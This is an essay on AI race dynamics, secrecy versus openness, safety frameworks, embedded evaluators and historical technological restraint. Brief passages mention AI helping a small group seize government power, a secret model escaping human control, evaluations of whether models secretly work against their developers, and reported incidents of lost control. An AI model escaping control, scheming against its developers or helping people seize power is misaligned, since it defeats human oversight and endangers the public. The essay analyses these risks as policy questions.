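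If alignment succeeded, the same few people would have unprecedented power. They could tell their AI to help them take over the government. Kokotajlo also describes a less deliberate route, in which they fear prosecution for risks they took earlier and ask the AI how to avoid it. He used to think the answer was for good people to build AGI first, but he now thinks the situation would be chaotic enough to tempt good people too.

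His view of the race changed too. He once expected rivals to speed up when a company announced a milestone, but he now thinks they will move roughly as fast as they can either way. He also expects the Chinese government to find out what is happening through spying, even if the American public doesn't know. So the developer would suffer most of the drawbacks of secrecy and gain little from it.

Kokotajlo does not conclude that companies should publish everything. He wants the public to know what the latest systems can do, and scientists to study them and criticise the company's safety case, its argument that the system will not cause a catastrophe. The company would keep the weights away from terrorists. He suggests that chief executives publicly promise not to train AGI in secret, and that companies or governments adopt rules that would make it hard to break the promise. Once its models reached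 a set level, a company would:

- publish its best internal scores on every important measure of capability
- give at least ten thousand outside researchers closely monitored access to every model that it was still using internally
- publish an up-to-date safety case, invite comments and let employees criticise it without approval.

These measures would let far more people examine the company than Dario Amodei's preferred approach of embedding evaluators in it, but each person would see less. Kokotajlo estimates that 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower would go into examining the models and safety arguments. This is a guess about effort, and ten times as many people would not necessarily find ten times as many faults. He also concedes that the same small, biased group would still make the decisions. The public would hear about a bad decision sooner but could not stop it without a law or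 a regulator.

Kokotajlo accepts that hostile groups would learn some things earlier, though he expects company leaders and officials to exaggerate this drawback. Some of the ten thousand researchers might also help a competitor imitate the model, however closely the company watched them. He says he is less confident in these measures than in his argument against secrecy.

AI companies have begun to accept a small part of this. In November 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* announced that the company would publish its progress on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, even though the figures were commercially sensitive. Publishing a single measure of capability is still much less open than letting thousands of strangers test an unreleased model. OpenAI complained that it was making important safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories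 had comparable standards. Christiano's lectures the same month included transparency among the steps he thinks should begin immediately.

### How secrecy can protect mistakes

Kokotajlo's argument is about a few decisive months, while the engineering professor Arthur Kantrowitz (1989) argued more broadly that secrecy gradually damages the institutions that rely on it. He took his title, *The Weapon of Openness*, from a phrase by the physicist Niels Bohr. According to The Conversation's *Open science to fight big threats like the nuclear bomb*, Bohr wanted Western leaders to tell the Soviet Union about the atomic bomb because he believed fear of secret breakthroughs would drive an arms race.

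Kantrowitz thought that a democracy's openness could make it stronger even if its adversary stayed secretive. Science advances when people try new ideas and eliminate errors. Scientists can correct an ordinary error without embarrassing anyone important, but powerful people want to keep a "cherished" error for the sake of their prestige, politics or money. Critics can attack a cherished error at meetings and in journals if the science is open, but in a secret project they have to win a political fight against their superiors, who also control what they are allowed to know.

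He believed the damage spreads, because officials who see colleagues use secrecy to hide failures and win promotion without being caught learn to do the same. He quoted a 1982 order by President Reagan that forbade classifying information to hide crimes, inefficiency or embarrassment, and read its prohibitions as a list of common uses of secrecy. *Security Classification of Information* describes how officials claim that anyone who knew what they know would agree with them, but then withhold that knowledge, so citizens and even most members of Congress have to take their word for it.

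Kantrowitz made an exception for emergencies. He thought a new organisation, such as the scientific bodies created at the start of the Second World War, could bring in people with honest habits and work well in secret for a short time. A defender of secret AI development could argue that a two-year project would finish before those habits weakened. But AI companies already have a great deal of money and reputation tied up in the belief that their models are safe enough to keep building. If that belief is wrong, they could be reluctant to correct it even at the start of a secret project.

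Kantrowitz's best example is his reply to Bobby Inman, a former director of the National Security Agency (NSA), who objected to open research on cryptography. Inman feared that a handful of mathematicians with no access to the agency's secrets would alert other countries to weaknesses in their codes, or invent codes that the NSA could not break. Kantrowitz replied that if a few outsiders could find what other countries' secret agencies had missed, they could also find what the NSA had missed. He proposed funding small open research programmes alongside secret ones and keeping the two separate. Outside researchers who test AI models could play a similar role. Inman's concern was also reasonable, because whatever the mathematicians published would help adversaries too.

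The wider historical claim is weaker. Kantrowitz notes that technology developed fastest in the most open societies, but those societies also had markets, wealth and stable laws. He acknowledges that researchers like him are biased towards openness because they build their careers on publishing. Private companies also routinely develop successful products in secret. But they eventually have to sell those products, and customers and competitors expose the bad ones. A company that released nothing before superintelligence would not face that test until the stakes were highest.

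### The facts in dispute

Bostrom and Kokotajlo disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Bostrom objects mainly to publishing research and code, which Kokotajlo would let companies keep secret. Both want outsiders to help with safety. They disagree mainly about whether companies should disclose what their systems can do. Bostrom cites a simple mathematical model in which developers who can see one another's progress take more risks, while Kokotajlo thinks developers are already going as fast as they can. If Kokotajlo is right, rivals' spending and release dates should hardly change when a company announces a breakthrough.

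The arguments for secret and for open development also rest on different assumptions about how a developer would use a lead. Bostrom values a lead because it allows a pause, but a developer might use it to build something still more powerful. OpenAI says it paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026 for safety and security work, although this put it at a real competitive disadvantage. So a developer will sometimes slow down even when rivals are close. But one pause is weak evidence that a company would stop for six months with superintelligence almost finished, particularly if nobody outside knew there was a reason to stop.

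The case for openness depends heavily on whether outsiders find dangerous faults that insiders miss. A company could test this fairly cheaply by giving several independent groups a model that its own staff had already approved, then counting the serious problems that only the outsiders found. It would also need to check how much the outsiders had learned about making AI more powerful. If the outsiders found few additional serious problems, a few dozen careful insiders might be enough for the technical work, though Kokotajlo's fears about power would remain.

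It is also unclear whether a company can explain why its AI is safe without revealing how to build it. Kokotajlo thinks a safety case would do little to speed up a rival. MIRI's experience suggests that the two kinds of knowledge can be hard to separate, at least for basic ideas. A safety case detailed enough to convince a sceptic may have to describe how the company trained the model. If so, the company could show the details only to a few trusted reviewers, which would protect its methods but leave the public relying once more on a small group's judgement.

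Developers can change most of these choices as they learn more. They can publish a result they held back, or stop sharing new research. But once a company has released a model's weights, it cannot get the copies back. Wrongly releasing weights is therefore harder to correct than wrongly withholding them, unless the secret model escapes human control or lets its owners seize power before anyone outside can object.

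## What difference one company makes

The first premise of the inevitability argument is that if one developer stopped, others would build powerful AI nearly as soon. Open-weight models help test this premise, because researchers can measure how long after the leading developers release their best models someone gives away an equally good one. The break-even comparison for joining the race also depends on how much a careful company speeds everyone up and how much safer it makes its rivals, both of which are much harder to observe.

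### How far behind the others are

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines dozens of benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. On this index, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, and *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the gap has widened slightly since October 2025. In a separate comparison, Epoch AI found that Chinese developers have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

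The leading American companies are much closer to one another. On Epoch AI's list of record holders, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro took the top score on 31 March 2025 and OpenAI's o3 took it back 16 days later. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026. Two days later, Epoch AI's newsletter reported that it had scored a record 174, five points above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so a five-point lead is roughly four months of progress. But on 17 November Epoch AI reported that OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied Fable 5.2. OpenAI could hardly have copied Fable 5.2 in eight days, so it must have been close to that level already.

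Converting points into months gives only a rough answer. The average gap between open and closed models is 8 points, which would take nearly seven months to gain at the average pace, but Epoch AI measures the lag as four months. Scores jump when companies release new models, so the two methods can give different results.

The measured lag of open models also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, puts them 4 to 6 months behind on tests whose questions are public but 8 to 10 months behind on private ones. Developers can prepare a model for a public test, deliberately or not, so the longer estimate is probably more accurate. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag in hacking ability at 6 to 7 months in October 2026. A lag of that length delays the spread of dangerous abilities only briefly. The same page describes how GLM 5.3, an open-weight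 model, turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes, for roughly $1,000 per attack.

Some observers think China has already caught up. Business Today (2026) quotes Stanford University's 2026 AI Index as finding that the gap between the US and China "has effectively closed", since Anthropic's best model led by only 2.7% in March. But a small difference in scores can represent several months of work. The size of the gap also depends on which American model is used for comparison. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) examines Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July. On the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot itself published, Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 and GPT-5.6 Sol on 19, but Claude Fable 5 on only 12.

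All these measurements give lags of months. If Anthropic or OpenAI had stopped in the autumn of 2026, the other would probably have reached the same scores within weeks or months, so the premise looks right about a single company for now. That may change if recursive self-improvement is as strong as Paul Christiano fears, because a company six months behind could then trail by as much progress as the field made in the previous decade.

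### What followers owe to the leader

A capability lag measures how quickly a follower progresses with a leader ahead of it. Without a leader, it would probably progress more slowly, because leaders make their rivals' work easier in at least three ways.

A company that goes first shows the others what works. In September 2024 OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. According to Epoch AI, the frontier has since advanced more than twice as fast as models without this ability. OpenAI did not publish its method, but every other developer now knew that the idea was worth pursuing. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released its own reasoning model, R1, in January 2025, and *How far behind are open models?* finds that the gap between open and closed models was smallest at about that time. The dates don't show how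 long DeepSeek would have taken if OpenAI had not gone first. But developers could have trained GPT-2 a decade before they thought of doing so, which suggests that DeepSeek might have taken much longer.

Leading companies also train their rivals' future staff. Anthropic's founders learned their trade at OpenAI, and researchers such as Jacob Coxon have worked at both companies. Researchers who change jobs will remember which experiments failed, even if they take no documents with them.

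The third kind of help is distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. A developer can ask a rival's model a very large number of questions and train its own model on the answers. On 8 September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of doing this on an "industrial" scale, The Next Web reported that month. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using it to build competing models. Anthropic has not always treated distillation as urgent. In October 2024, according to the policy's changelog, it removed protection against distillation from its basic security standard because the models stored under that standard were not yet dangerous enough to need it.

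People disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap. Reuters reported in November 2026 that, according to an unnamed American official, Washington considered it the main reason. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several, and Chinese officials had defended it in talks in July as a standard technique. An official who wants tighter controls has reason to stress copying, while people close to the Chinese companies have reason to stress their engineers' skill. Distillation can't be the whole explanation, since Moonshot still had to build and train a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, the largest yet released with open weights.

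How much this dependence matters depends on which companies stop. If only Anthropic stopped, Chinese companies could go on learning from OpenAI and Google, and the delay would be about as short as the lags suggest. Holden Karnofsky expects that Anthropic's researchers, customers and computing power would go to its rivals, which might make the delay even shorter.

If every American company stopped, the lag between American and Chinese developers could greatly understate the delay. Suppose Chinese developers are seven months behind and would work at half their present speed once they had nobody to learn from. They could still learn from the existing American models for the seven months it took to catch up, but would then need four years to make the progress that American companies would have made in two. The world would reach that level after 55 months instead of 24, a delay of 31 months, whereas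 the lag alone would suggest a delay of seven. The halved speed is an invented figure, and Chinese developers might be perfectly able to lead. But the example shows why a short lag is poor evidence about what would happen if a whole country stopped, even though it is good evidence about the effect of one company stopping.

### Whether a careful company speeds up the race

OpenAI's founders wanted it to be a safer alternative to Google, so its effect on Google is the obvious test of the charge that careful newcomers speed up the race. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. In January 2023 Microsoft announced that it would invest several billion dollars more in OpenAI, and on 6 February Google announced a rival chatbot, Bard. Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, told The Verge that month that he wanted people to know "we made them dance", meaning Google. On 14 March OpenAI released GPT-4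 and Anthropic released Claude. In April Google merged its two main AI laboratories.

This is good evidence that ChatGPT made Google release a chatbot sooner. It is weaker evidence that ChatGPT sped up the underlying research, at least at first, because Google built Bard on a language model it had announced in 2021 but kept from the public. The larger effect probably came through investment. Capital spending by the biggest cloud computing companies has quadrupled since GPT-4, according to Epoch AI's newsletter, and AI investment totaled $581.7 billion in Stanford's latest index, according to Caixin Global (2026). Much of that money buys the chips that developers use to train better models.

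Investors would presumably have noticed language models eventually without ChatGPT. Google, Meta and others were already building them, and the methods kept improving as developers made the models larger. So OpenAI should be blamed only for however much it hastened or increased the spending that followed. Nobody has a credible estimate of that effect, but given the order of events in those five months, it is hard to believe there was none.

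Anthropic's early history, however, largely supports the inevitability argument. Anthropic held back the first version of Claude in 2022 and so did not start the chatbot boom, but the boom began before the end of the year anyway, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. Anthropic's restraint therefore delayed the boom by a few months at most.

Anthropic's later conduct is harder to excuse on those grounds. By 2026 it was setting records, and Moonshot was measuring Kimi K3 against Claude models as well as OpenAI's. By the account of its chief executive, Amodei, Anthropic also contributes to the acceleration that worries him most. He writes that AI has been advancing drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because of recursive self-improvement, which he says is starting to happen at Anthropic and other companies.

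The measurements don't clearly show that Anthropic sped up AI progress. Epoch AI describes the frontier's rise since September 2024 as linear, and Anthropic grew from a modest competitor into a leader during that period. If a third strong company had greatly accelerated progress, one might expect the line to bend upwards. But progress might have slowed without the extra competition, in which case a straight line would hide the effect. The clearest change of pace in the data came with a technical discovery, reasoning models, rather than with a new competitor.

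Another strong company can also do harm without speeding up progress at the frontier, because it shortens the lead that Nick Bostrom hoped a developer could use to work on safety. In November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were only about a week apart.

### Safety frameworks, and how they loosened

Anthropic has long said that it can make up for this harm by starting a "race to the top", in which companies compete to be safe as well as capable. Its best example is the Responsible Scaling Policy, the safety framework it first published in September 2023. In it, Anthropic promised that if a model passed a set level of capability, such as being able to help people make biological weapons, it would protect the model with stricter safeguards.

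Anthropic (2026) says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted frameworks broadly similar to its own "within a few months". That is accurate for OpenAI, whose framework appeared in December 2023, but slightly understates the delay for Google DeepMind, whose framework appeared in May 2024. GovAI counts 11 other companies that have adopted a framework since Anthropic did. Anthropic also says that some companies have installed filters like its own to block requests for help with biological weapons, and that the frameworks influenced laws in California, New York and the European Union.

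Anthropic is only partly responsible for the spread of responsible scaling policies. In its governance framework, OpenAI credits METR with originally proposing them. Governments also pressed for them. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks of this kind, and some might never have done so without that pressure. Anthropic probably made the idea easier to accept by showing that a leading company could adopt such a policy and stay in business. No one knows how much later the frameworks would have come without Anthropic.

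Publishing a framework is also easier than following it when that requires a sacrifice. Anthropic's original policy, as quoted by PC Gamer, "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety measures fell behind. Anthropic still called the policy a public commitment in 2025. Semafor reported that the February 2026 revision dropped the pledge to pause, and GovAI's closer reading confirms this.

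However, the pledge was less firm than it sounded. GovAI found an escape clause in a footnote. In 2023 it covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version of the policy, from October 2024, was much looser and let Anthropic lower its safeguards if any other developer was about to pass one of its danger thresholds without equivalent protections. Many people still took the pledge as binding, and GovAI faults Anthropic for not correcting them.

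OpenAI adopted a comparable clause six months later. It wrote in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it "may adjust our requirements" if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The clause required OpenAI to first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards at a more protective level. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause. The same update removed the danger of AI persuading or manipulating people from the framework, leaving OpenAI to handle it through other policies. Given the dates, OpenAI could have borrowed the escape clause from Anthropic along with the rest of the idea, but there is no direct evidence that it did.

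Anthropic's main reason for the 2026 change was the danger of pausing alone. One executive told Time magazine, in a remark Semafor quotes, that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic also gave reasons that have less to do with competition:

- The thresholds turned out to be vague. Its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue that the risk is low, but the tests don't prove that the risk is high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out, and more powerful models were available before such studies could finish.
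- Some of the safeguards may be impossible for a company to build alone. The research organisation RAND judged that the highest level of security against theft by foreign states is "currently not possible".
- Federal politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth, and governments had acted slowly on safety.

GovAI mentions another reason, which is less flattering to Anthropic but seems plausible. Declaring that a model had passed a threshold would trigger expensive measures or even a pause, so the company had an incentive not to.

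Anthropic lowered none of its existing safeguards and added some new duties. It now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, which also covers unreleased models that pose significant extra risks. If Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that rivals are just as dangerous, its board and an oversight trust must both approve the decision to go ahead. It has also made the race to the top a formal commitment by promising a serious effort to match any competitor's better safeguard that it could adopt at similar cost, though it says it won't necessarily delay a model to do so.

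Later revisions tightened the policy in some ways and loosened it in others. In April 2026 the trust gained the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. In July Anthropic narrowed its definition of dramatic AI-driven progress. It will not consider the threshold crossed if the overall rate of progress is steady, even if it estimates that progress would be far slower without AI's help. This change probably also narrows its two promises to delay, which apply only to models above the threshold.

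The more serious problem is that one careless rival could both allow OpenAI to lower its safeguards and release Anthropic from its promise to adopt the strongest ones. OpenAI's condition is met if one important rival has weak safeguards, while Anthropic's promise applies only if all its nearest rivals have the strongest safeguards or it has a clear lead. If every company is careful, the same conditions help to keep them careful.

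GovAI feared that others would use Anthropic's revision as an excuse, but OpenAI has not obviously done so. In May 2026, three months after the revision, OpenAI (2026) published a document explaining how it complied with Californian and European law, and wrote that its existing framework "remains the foundation" of its approach. However, OpenAI already had an escape clause, and the law now limits how far companies can weaken their commitments.

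### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Anthropic again tried to lead by example when Amodei committed the company to giving embedded evaluators ongoing access. He wanted them to check whether the company kept its safety promises, report incidents and help assess how it trained its models. He also called on governments to require the same of other frontier companies.

AI companies had already used outside testers. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) described OpenAI's use of them. In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all let METR examine their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Amodei's version was permanent and gave outsiders a much wider view of the company.

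Sam Altman promised almost at once, on 12 September, that OpenAI would also give evaluators employee-level access, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. No other episode in this history shows one company's promise prompting a rival's so quickly. The companies then had to agree on terms with the evaluators, and both were more cautious than their leaders had sounded.

Anthropic's first partner was the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years, and that there are no standards yet for what evaluators should see or how they should report it. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly and that the two already run a joint business group. In an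 open letter, a group of evaluators objected to embedding firms that have other significant business with the company they assess. The arrangement resembles what Dave Karpf had in mind when he brought up Enron's auditors.

Another dispute was over what evaluators could publish. Two people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* said that both companies wanted strict control over this as late as 5 October. The companies worried that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals, and one idea under discussion was to have employees watch the evaluators work. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports. Anthropic had apparently softened its position by 8 October.

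A week later Anthropic announced its agreement with METR. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish everything relevant to safety, since some of it would help criminals or competitors. Evaluators can see the private evidence and publish their conclusions. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they may challenge in public. METR is in the highest tier, with similar publication rights and much wider access.

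On 16 November OpenAI named four assessors in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI often approves the members of the assessors' teams and chooses which employees they can talk to. The published terms compare as follows:

| Evaluator | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
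| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices. Six people have roughly the access of Anthropic's own risk assessors | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto findings |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developers. Six people, four months | OpenAI can withhold information. Apollo can publish what employees say only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
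| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success | Narrower than METR's own proposal. The scope of a second assessment is not yet agreed |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests. Six weeks | Approved models, documents and researchers only. No public results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
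| Goodfire at OpenAI | Training runs, studied through the internal workings of the models | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will publish some findings |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes its six weeks as an initial exercise, and Apollo has the right to tell readers when OpenAI refuses to confirm something. These are useful investigations by capable groups, but, as thezvi observes, none checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, which was the first task on Amodei's list. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive than Altman had promised. Mikita Balesni, one of three safety researchers OpenAI had recently dismissed, recalled hearing the assessors bargain for small improvements in access. He said he asked colleagues why these conversations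 were happening, given Altman's public commitment. He may have had a grievance, but the terms in the table support his complaint.

OpenAI faced other pressures besides Anthropic's example. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* links the announcement to the Hugging Face incident and to a lawsuit that California filed the same week, in which its attorney general counted 80 incidents of lost control at OpenAI. OpenAI cited the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, under which it and other companies had promised independent assessments. The speed of Altman's pledge suggests that Anthropic influenced what OpenAI promised, but it is much harder to say what influenced the weaker programme that OpenAI started two months later.

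### What would measure the effect

The direct way to learn what one company contributes is to see what happens when it stops. Researchers could compare rivals' hiring, chip orders and release dates before and after OpenAI's pause in September 2026 and Anthropic's delay to its next model. But the two companies slowed down in the same few months, partly in response to the same incident, and their rivals had planned that autumn's models long before. A clean test would need one leading company to stop for a year or so, for a reason that did not affect the others, and no company has offered to do this.

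Distillation would be easier to study. If American companies blocked it and the Chinese lag grew from seven months to 15, the official quoted by Reuters would look right. If the lag hardly changed, that would suggest Chinese developers hadn't needed much help from distillation. But American limits on chip exports may change at the same time, and a Chinese company that loses access to Claude can still learn from another developer's open-weight model.

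The best evidence on whether one company's products speed up its rivals is probably in the companies' internal files. A plan that moved a release forward or doubled a budget, and gave a rival's product as the reason, would be stronger evidence than publicly known dates. Lawsuits sometimes make internal documents public, as Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI did with its founders' emails. But even such a plan would not show what the company would have done a year later without the rival's product.

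To measure the race to the top, researchers would look for a costly safeguard that Anthropic adopted when no new law or accident was pushing its rivals to do the same. They could then see which rivals copied it, how soon, and whether they used it or only described it. They could also watch what rivals did when Anthropic dropped a safeguard. But there are only about a dozen companies, and they all react to the same news and are increasingly subject to the same laws, so even a clear pattern might have several explanations.

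The embedded evaluators may offer a better test than most of whether companies compete over safety. OpenAI and Transluce plan a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, with access to more models and to information on how test results affect release decisions. If OpenAI moves towards the terms METR has at Anthropic before a law or court requires it, competition over safety will be a more convincing explanation than it is now.

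## Technologies that people chose not to build

The short lags between AI companies suggest that one company's withdrawal would achieve little. Some people go much further and believe that nobody, including governments, ever holds back a valuable technology permanently. Karpf's *the myth of technological inevitability* quotes Andy Grove of the chipmaker Intel, who said in 1998 that "whatever can be done, will be done". A single clear counterexample would refute that as a general law. It is harder to tell whether AI could be another, because the technologies people have held back differ from it in important ways.

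### How researchers collect the cases

AI Impacts, which also runs the surveys of AI researchers, studies what it calls resisted technological temptations. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* defines these as situations in which somebody might have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harms that would not directly affect them. The group finds candidates by brainstorming, asking around and reading, then picks promising ones to study. It has investigated three closely, and AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* estimates what people gave up in each:

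- **Geoengineering**, which would cool the planet artificially: $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century. Scientists and environmental groups have opposed even the experiments that would have to come first.
- **Nuclear power**, in some countries: $1 billion to $10 billion and 1,000 to 10,000 lives a year. Italy banned it, and American safety rules made plants about ten times as expensive to build.
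- **Human challenge trials**, which deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine: $1 trillion to $10 trillion and 100,000 to a million lives during the COVID-19 pandemic. Ethics boards rarely allow them.

These sums are large, but hardly anyone could have earned them. A vaccine maker that finished a month early would have saved many lives without necessarily selling many more doses. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* calls this the biggest reason to doubt that the cases show strong resistance to temptation, and predicts that companies will capture the value of AI more easily. But AI developers who fear extinction have a motive for restraint that the definition leaves out, since they would die too.

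Matthijs Maas, who studies law and technology, has gathered a much longer list of about 160 candidate cases of restraint, many of which he says need much more analysis. His *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) defines restraint as a decision to hold off indefinitely on developing a technology, or at least on deploying it. The cases include nuclear-powered aircraft, a Soviet forerunner of the internet, and the physicist Edward Teller's plan for a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one that destroyed Hiroshima.

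Some of Maas's examples of delay involved no decision to hold back. People wove cloth for five thousand years before anyone introduced the flying shuttle in 1733, apparently because nobody had thought of it. In other cases the technology may have been worse. Maas suggests that early electric cars declined because drivers saw petrol cars as more masculine, but the poor batteries of the time seem a better explanation.

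He also argues that people underestimate how common restraint is, because they remember arms races and forget weapons that were planned but never built. That is plausible, but neither collection shows how often restraint succeeds. Both were compiled by looking for cases of restraint, and nobody has used the same standard to count the dangerous technologies that people did build.

### The recombinant DNA moratorium

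In 1971 Janet Mertz, a doctoral student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, planned to put genes from a tumour virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. A scientist teaching a summer course she was taking feared that the bacteria could spread cancer, and she dropped the experiment. Within two years another student in the laboratory, John Morrow, had worked with Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer to clone frog genes in the same bacterium (Yi, 2025, *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*). Mertz's decision therefore did little to hold back gene cloning, but the alarm over her plan led to a conference on laboratory hazards in 1973.

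The next year, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974) asked researchers throughout the world to defer two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new toxins or new antibiotic resistance, and the other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. The pause was to last until scientists understood the hazards better or could stop the molecules from spreading. The signatories, eleven leading scientists, admitted they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk".

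According to Berg's *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (2004), many scientists protested the pause in recombinant DNA research, but everyone complied. In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed, though not unanimously, to resume the work under strict rules. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued detailed guidelines in July 1976. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* explains that legislators proposed various controls but passed none. The NIH could enforce its guidelines anyway because it paid for most of the research. It relaxed them within a few years, as experience showed that the dangers were minimal.

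The voluntary moratorium lasted about seven months, and the scientists had a selfish reason for it. *Trust in Science* quotes Berg's recollection that they "feared that a public debate would place crippling restrictions on molecular biology".

Commercial interests soon strained the rules. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique during the moratorium, and Boyer co-founded the drug company Genentech in April 1976. Early in 1977, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, who were racing to clone the insulin gene, used a loop of bacterial DNA that the NIH had not yet certified. Yi reports that they kept working with the resulting clones after discovering the breach and destroyed them only later. Imperiale and Casadevall (2025) point out in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* that private companies have nevertheless followed the guidelines voluntarily.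 Berg doubts that a meeting like Asilomar would work as well on today's disputes, partly because so much money is at stake.

### Cloned and edited children

Soon after scientists in Edinburgh cloned Dolly the sheep, the physicist Richard Seed announced that he would clone a human before anyone could ban it. "Cloning is inevitable. If I don't do it, someone else will," he wrote in WIRED in 1998. In February 2001, the magazine predicted that somebody would clone a human within 12 months. More than 25 years later, there is no credible evidence that anyone has.

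President Clinton stopped federal funding for human cloning research, and Research Money's *Resistance is futile, or is it?* reports that most countries now ban reproductive cloning. Karpf thinks predictions of human cloning failed because they relied on a myth of the lone genius. Cloning Dolly the sheep took 277 attempts, and a secret project to clone a human would have needed a whole team willing to deceive their university's ethics board and risk their careers.

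That explains how restraint worked, but human cloning was also easy to give up, because a clone is only a twin born later and infertile couples had other treatments.

Heritable gene editing, which changes an embryo's DNA in a way its descendants would inherit, has a larger potential market because it might prevent genetic disease. In 2015 the organisers of an international summit declared that it would be irresponsible to use it to make babies before scientists had settled the safety questions and society broadly agreed. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. He had kept the pregnancy secret from the public, and a Chinese court later found that his team had forged ethics documents. The court sentenced him to three years in prison, and China then made implanting edited embryos a specific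 crime.

He showed that a small team could get round the rules, but no other scientist has openly followed him in the eight years since his announcement, though that may change. Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance* describes three start-ups that considered editing embryos for pregnancy. One closed after its founders fell out, and its co-founder Cathy Tie started another, Origin Genomics. When NPR visited in September for *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026), the company was testing its tools on stem cells from donated embryos. American law still forbids using edited embryos to make babies, and Tie hopes to change people's minds.

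A ban on editing embryos can be useful even if someone occasionally breaks it, because each breach directly affects only a few people. The same may not be true of superintelligence. AI Impacts warns that a single powerful system might endanger the whole world, in which case rules as effective as those on nuclear power would not be good enough.

### Nuclear weapons

The hydrogen bomb is the clearest case of failed restraint. After the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, the American government considered a crash programme to build a weapon that might be a thousand times as powerful. Its scientific advisers, led by Robert Oppenheimer, had helped build the atomic bomb in the Manhattan Project. All eight who met that October advised against the programme. Six wanted the United States never to build such a weapon. The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted it to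 invite other countries to renounce the weapon too. The advisers argued that America's existing atomic bombs could deter a Soviet hydrogen bomb.

President Truman overruled the advisers who opposed building a hydrogen bomb on 31 January 1950, largely because he feared that the Soviet Union would build one first. The United States tested a hydrogen bomb in November 1952, and the Soviet Union tested a comparable design three years later. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet weapon, later wrote that Stalin would have seen American restraint as a trick or as stupidity. If he was right, the advisers could at best have delayed the hydrogen bomb. They could refuse to recommend it, but they had no power to stop other scientists who were eager to work on it.

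Governments have been much better at limiting how many countries have nuclear weapons. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, yet only nine do today. Maas counts 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states began or considered, most of which they abandoned. Sweden gave up its programme in the 1960s and still has no nuclear weapons. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them around 1990. The United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan to stop, and treaties helped many states trust that their neighbours would not build bombs either.

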